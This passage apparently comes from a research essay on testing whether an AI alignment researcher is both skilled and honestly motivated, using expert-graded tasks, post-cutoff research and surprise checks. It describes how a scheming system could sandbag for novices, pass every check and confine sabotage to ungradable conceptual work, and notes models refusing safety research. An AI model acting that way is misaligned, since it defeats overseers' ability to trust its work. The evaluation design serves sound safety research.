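The first is work that only experts can grade. Non-experts judge an AI system's answers, with whatever help the laboratory plans to use on real alignment research, such as listening to two AI systems debate. Experts then grade the same answers to find out how often the non-experts were misled. Carlsmith suggests a similar test in which physicists from other specialities would try to reproduce recent string theory results with an AI system that had never seen them. He also suggests planting subtle errors in philosophical arguments and testing whether people can find them with the system's help.

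For the paired design, the evaluator would choose tasks from both fields that experts can grade and run each one twice, telling the system once that a specialist will grade its work and once that a novice will. A system doing its best should produce much the same work both times, so one that does worse work for the novice has the skill and isn't using it. Because a system might also simplify its writing to help a novice, the evaluator should request the same technical report in both runs.

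The second substitute is research finished after the system's training data ends. The answer exists, but the system can't have memorised it. An evaluator could describe an experiment from a recent paper and ask the system for the result, or ask it to solve the paper's problem from scratch. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, but an evaluator who uses published work would have to restrict web access.

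Little such research is available for a new model, and the supply shrinks with every release because each successor has usually been trained on more of it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some experiments on weaker models with older training data, for which there are more finished results. These experiments help researchers study how ability generalises, but they don't measure the newest system. Published research is also a biased sample, because papers mostly report methods that worked. A system that always predicted success would score well without any judgement, so an evaluator should include failed projects.

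Both substitutes can test how well a system combines evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues consider one of the hardest parts of a safety assessment. They propose scoring a system's predictions about groups of events that depend on one another, such as whether five experiments that use the same measuring tool will succeed.

Both substitutes differ from the real task. Experts can grade a string theory calculation because the field has methods for settling such questions, but nobody has comparable methods for settling how an AI system far more capable than people would behave. Success on the substitutes makes a system's judgement on the real task more credible, and failure would be a very good reason not to trust that judgement.

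### What a scheming system does to the inference

Any inference from graded to ungraded work assumes that the system behaves in much the same way on both, but a scheming system has a reason to behave differently. If it does well wherever people can check and spoils some of the work they can't, its graded results will look like an honest system's. If a schemer would pass graded tasks as often as an honest system, passing them is good evidence of skill but no evidence of aim. An evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is scheming should still think so after it passes a hundred tasks.

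Carlsmith adds that scheming makes comparisons between fields less reliable. Two kinds of research might be equally easy to automate with a willing system, but a scheming one could make one kind much harder to automate. He also points out that people have a good record of judging research in physics and biology, but those fields have seldom faced much deliberate sabotage.

An evaluator can get some information about a system's aim by grading work that the system had reason to think nobody would check. Suppose a schemer spoils one in twenty such tasks and graders always recognise spoiled work. If they check 60 tasks at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one spoiled task. The test works only if the system can't tell which tasks will be graded, a condition that training with weak supervision also depends on. It also works only if graders can recognise sabotage.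 They may not be able to in conceptual research, and a schemer could confine its sabotage to that.

Together, the paired tasks, the human baseline and the elicitation run can give a fairly good measure of skill on work that people can grade. They can also catch a system whose effort visibly depends on the purpose or the audience. But a system careful enough to behave the same wherever people can check would pass, and only process evidence could expose it.

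### Why a pass on aim does not carry over

A laboratory that replaces a system with a stronger one can usually assume that the new one has the old one's skills. Bowkis and colleagues make this assumption when they model a series of agents. There is no similar reason to assume that the new system has the old one's aims, because it is trained with different data and rewards. Successive Claude models have already varied widely in how often they refused to help with safety research, so even a tendency that developers can easily measure isn't stable between releases.

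A clean result on the old test may also be weaker evidence about the new system, because a more capable system is likely to be better at recognising a test. Bowkis and colleagues describe a more abrupt version of this problem. Several pieces of safety research may all assume that a system can't do some particular thing, such as interfere with its own training. If a successor learns to do it, all of that evidence fails at once, even if the pieces seemed independent.

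If the automated alignment researcher is a motivational milestone, a laboratory has to reach it again with each new model. The laboratory can reuse the human baseline, the most expensive part of the design, as long as the tasks are still secret and people's tools haven't changed much. But it has to repeat the elicitation run, the changes of purpose and audience, and the surprise checks on every new model, and it should do so before that model starts work on aligning the next one.
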